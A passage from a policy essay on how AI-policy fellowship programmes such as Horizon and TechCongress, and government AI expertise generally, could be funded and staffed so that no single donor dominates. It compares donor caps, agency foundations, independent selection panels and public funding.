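A strict cap can also prevent a programme from starting. Under a 25% limit, the largest donor can give at most a third of what all the others give together. Since Horizon apparently had no other donors in 2022, that limit would have barred Good Ventures from giving it anything. Phasing the cap in would be more realistic, perhaps with no limit in the first year, 50% by the third and 25% by the fifth.

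Programmes with different names may share funding. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, according to Impala. These sums are too small to give Horizon control over the recipients. But a senator who takes fellows from several programmes to get independent advice might not know that one of them helps fund the others.

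The largest recent example of pooling in AI is Humanity AI, which ten foundations announced in October 2025 with a commitment of $500 million over five years. Its members include Ford, Packard, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network. They make some grants themselves and put other money into a common fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. Humanity AI supports work on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. It could pay for a placement programme through the common fund, though it isn't one itself. Its members don't seem to have published how much of the $500 million each is contributing.

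### Counting donors and counting views

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the companies' shares. The same sum works for donors. Dividing one by it gives the effective number of donors, which is the number of equal donors that would be just as concentrated:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of each donor's share squared)

Suppose three donors give 80%, 10% and 10% of a programme's funding. The squares of their shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.66, so the effective number of donors is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The programme is nearly as dependent as if it had one donor. Four donors who give 25% each have an effective number of 4. A 25% cap on each donor's share therefore guarantees an effective number of at least 4, and a 20% cap guarantees at least 5.

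If three of the four equal donors share a worldview and are counted as one, they supply 75% of the money, and the effective number of donors falls to 1.6. Each donor still gives 25%, but a fellow whose views upset one of the three is likely to upset the other two.

The table adds estimates for Horizon, based on Grantable's list of grants for 2022 to 2024. The listed grants add up to slightly more than Horizon's reported revenue, so the shares are approximate.

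| Case | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Three donors giving 80%, 10% and 10% | 1.5 |
| Four equal donors | 4.0 |
| Four equal donors, counting three as one because they share a worldview | 1.6 |
| Horizon, counting each grantmaker in the filings separately | 3.6 |
| Horizon, if all the money in donor-advised funds came from Moskovitz and Tuna | 1.0 |
| Horizon, if it all came from one other donor | 2.0 |
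| Horizon, if it came from a great many small donors | 6.3 |

The same filings are consistent with Horizon having effectively one donor or having more diverse funding than TechCongress's cap requires. The truth is probably in between. Horizon could narrow the range by publishing the total share of its funding that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, directly or indirectly, without naming donors who want to stay private.

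A coalition of many donors, such as Humanity AI, may still lack a range of views. If its ten foundations contributed equally, the effective number of donors would be 10. But if eight of them had similar views on AI and were counted as one, the number would fall to 1.5, the same as for a programme with a single donor giving 80%. This assumption is plausible because the foundations chose to join a coalition with a common purpose. A placement programme that relied on Humanity AI might focus more on present harms than Horizon's first funder does, without being any more open to disagreement.

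Deciding which donors share a worldview requires judgment. David Sacks might put everyone who favours AI regulation in one group, while an AI ethics researcher would separate Ford from Coefficient Giving. Fellows also don't necessarily share their donors' views, since a single donor can deliberately fund people who disagree with it. The calculation is most useful for testing the claim that a programme must be balanced because it has many donors.

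### A foundation attached to an agency

Congress has chartered nonprofit foundations that raise private money for particular agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It has also authorised one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute. Congress sets the foundation's purposes, the agency says what it needs, and the foundation looks for donors and covers the costs. Such a foundation could pay for visiting researchers or computing power at CAISI.

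If the agency describes the post before anyone offers money, a donor can't easily invent one to suit its own agenda. The donor also deals with the foundation, not the official who will supervise the work.

Routing donations through a foundation does not keep donors and officials apart if the officials go around it, as happened at the NIH. In 2018 the agency ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking that was to be funded mostly by alcohol companies through the NIH's foundation. An internal review found that NIH officials had courted the companies and that the scientific case for the trial seemed slanted towards finding a health benefit.

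A dispute with the National Football League turned out better. The league had pledged $30 million to the foundation for medical research. In 2016, Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that the league had tried to steer $16 million away from a study of brain disease led by a scientist who had criticised the league. The league denied acting improperly. The NIH kept the scientist and funded the study itself, which it could do only because it had enough public money. CAISI, with its small budget, would find that much harder.

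The companies whose models CAISI tests are the most obvious donors to a NIST foundation, and its rules should exclude them first. A sensible rule would also exclude anyone with a large stake in those companies. If Good Ventures holds billions of dollars of Anthropic shares, as the company's critic Bass says, it would have to sell them before it could donate.

Agency foundations are also slow to set up. Congress authorised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's foundation in 1992, and it opened in 1995. The NIH's took about six years. Donations can make budget cuts easier to defend. The administration has proposed cutting NIST's budget by 28% for fiscal 2027, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026), even though it wants to give CAISI more. If a foundation filled the gap, NIST would depend more on donors.

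### Selection by the host office or an independent panel

Another approach keeps the same funding but has someone the donor doesn't pay choose the fellow. The host office is the obvious candidate, since it has to work with whoever is chosen. Horizon already gives offices a veto, but its fellows decide which hosts to pursue (Opportunity Desk, 2026), so an office can pick only from the people Horizon has accepted who also want to work there.

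Host selection would give offices more control if they described the expertise they needed before recruitment began, or could see every qualified applicant. Either would take time from offices that want a fellow because they are short of staff. Most would probably ask the programme for a shortlist, which would return the choice to the programme.

An independent panel avoids that problem. TechCongress' *Building Representative Government* describes a selection board whose members score applications separately, without seeing applicants' names, race, gender or political ideology. A senior staff member then advances the top 10% to 20% by average score to interviews with three or four staff. This makes it difficult to reward an applicant for agreeing with a donor, at least in the first round. However, an applicant's career at effective altruist organisations can still suggest their views even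 without a name, and the board's independence depends on who appoints it.

Fellows and congressional offices then interview each other. According to TechCongress (2026), the 16 fellows who arrived in January 2026 were to be divided equally between the parties. An equal split protects against favouring one party, but a donor with allies in both could still get what it wanted.

AAAS, a private organisation, selects scientists for placements in the executive branch, and federal agencies generally pay for them. Scientific societies sponsor many of its congressional fellows. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists NIST and the Defense Department among the agencies for 2026–2027. An agency that pays for its fellow has more reason to choose carefully, and the fellow has no donor to please. But the programme then depends on the agency's budget, and an agency that can't afford its own staff is unlikely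 to pay for fellows.

### Paying with public money

If Congress paid for its own AI experts, donors would have no part in choosing or paying them. This would not be expensive by federal standards. Even at the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress estimates for a technical employee at CAISI, one expert for each of the 36 standing committees in the House and Senate would cost $12.6 million a year, only slightly more than Horizon received in 2022.

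A revived Office of Technology Assessment would cost more and do a different job. When it closed in 1995, the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million, or about $47 million in today's money. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, so neither party could direct its studies alone. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress would only have to fund it. In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out.

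The office's main weakness was speed. A full assessment often took more than a year, and one on AI models would now be out of date before publication. A revived office would have to write shorter reports and answer questions by phone. It also wouldn't replace an adviser on a senator's own staff.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already does some of this work. Its science and technology team began in 2019 with about 50 people and grew to more than 100 within a few years. GAO spends around $230,000 per employee across the agency, so a team of 100 would cost roughly $23 million a year. Expanding this team would be quicker than starting a new office, because GAO already has the hiring system, the security clearances and the trust of both parties. But GAO works mainly for committees, so an individual senator who wants help with a bill by next week may have to wait.

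Agencies could match Horizon's highest starting salary by using a special pay authority for posts designated as critical, which allowed pay of up to $250,600 in 2025. Raising 30 researchers to that level from the usual ceiling of $195,200 would cost about $1.7 million a year before benefits. However, an agency needs approval for each critical post, and the law allows only 800 across the government.

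Britain's AI Security Institute uses a simpler method, paying technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus an allowance for scarce skills. In the top band, the allowance has exceeded the salary. Advertised packages have ranged from £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $190,000), and the highest is a little less than an American agency can pay without special permission. Unusually high pay therefore can't explain Britain's success in hiring, although AI salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco. The institute's budget of about £66 million a year, its computing power and its access to unreleased models probably matter at least as much as pay.

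Public and private money aren't completely separate even there. Backers of the institute's Alignment Project, which makes research grants, include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. This is less worrying than letting them pay the institute's testers, but a company whose models the institute examines still helps fund some of its work.

Public funding doesn't protect experts from politicians either. Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the federal government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. The government classed most of the departures as voluntary, though many people left because they feared dismissal, disagreed with policy or accepted a buyout. In 2025 House appropriators also proposed cutting GAO's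 budget roughly in half, though Congress eventually kept it level. Politicians, unlike foundations, at least answer to voters for such decisions. But a fellow paid by a donor may be safer when the government is dismissing scientists.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Independence from donors | Speed | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary with a firewall | Moderate, and weak if one donor supplies most of the money | Months | $5.2 million for Horizon in 2024 | Depends on renewed grants, though reserves help |
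| Pooled fund with a cap | Good if the cap counts original donors and their views differ | Slow to start, then months | $2.9 million for TechCongress in 2024 | Can survive the loss of any one donor |
| Agency foundation | Depends on which donors it excludes | Years to set up | Administration, plus whatever it raises for the agency | The charter lasts, but gifts may not |
| Host office or panel selection | Protects the choice of fellow but not the budget | Adds weeks | Little beyond reviewers' time | Depends on who pays |
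| Public funding | Complete for salaries, but politicians have control | Slow for new offices, faster for existing ones | $12.6 million for committee experts, about $47 million for a revived assessment office | Permanent posts, but exposed to each year's budget |

These designs protect different steps, so a programme can combine them. Within a year and at almost no cost, Horizon could add an independent selection board and publish the actual share of its funding that comes from each donor. A cap on each donor's share would take longer, because Horizon would have to find other large donors or turn money away. None of these changes would create a permanent government post.

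Some fellowship funders judge the programmes by whether government comes to employ the experts itself. Siegel Family Endowment (2023) argued that fellowships are a good way to bring expertise into government but inefficient to sustain, and that moving fellows into permanent jobs works better. The Hewlett Foundation, which has supported TechCongress, says the programme will have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it. TechCongress reports that after ten years of the programme, about a quarter of its fellows (35 of more than 130) have become full-time congressional staff.

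Donors could speed this up by shrinking their contribution on a fixed schedule. A donor might pay the whole salary in the first year and half in the second, and the office would pay all of it from the third year on. The office would have to decide early whether it valued the expert enough to give up something else. Committees could probably find the money more easily than individual House members, whose budgets are tight. Without a larger allowance from Congress, this schedule would therefore mostly help offices that were already better staffed.
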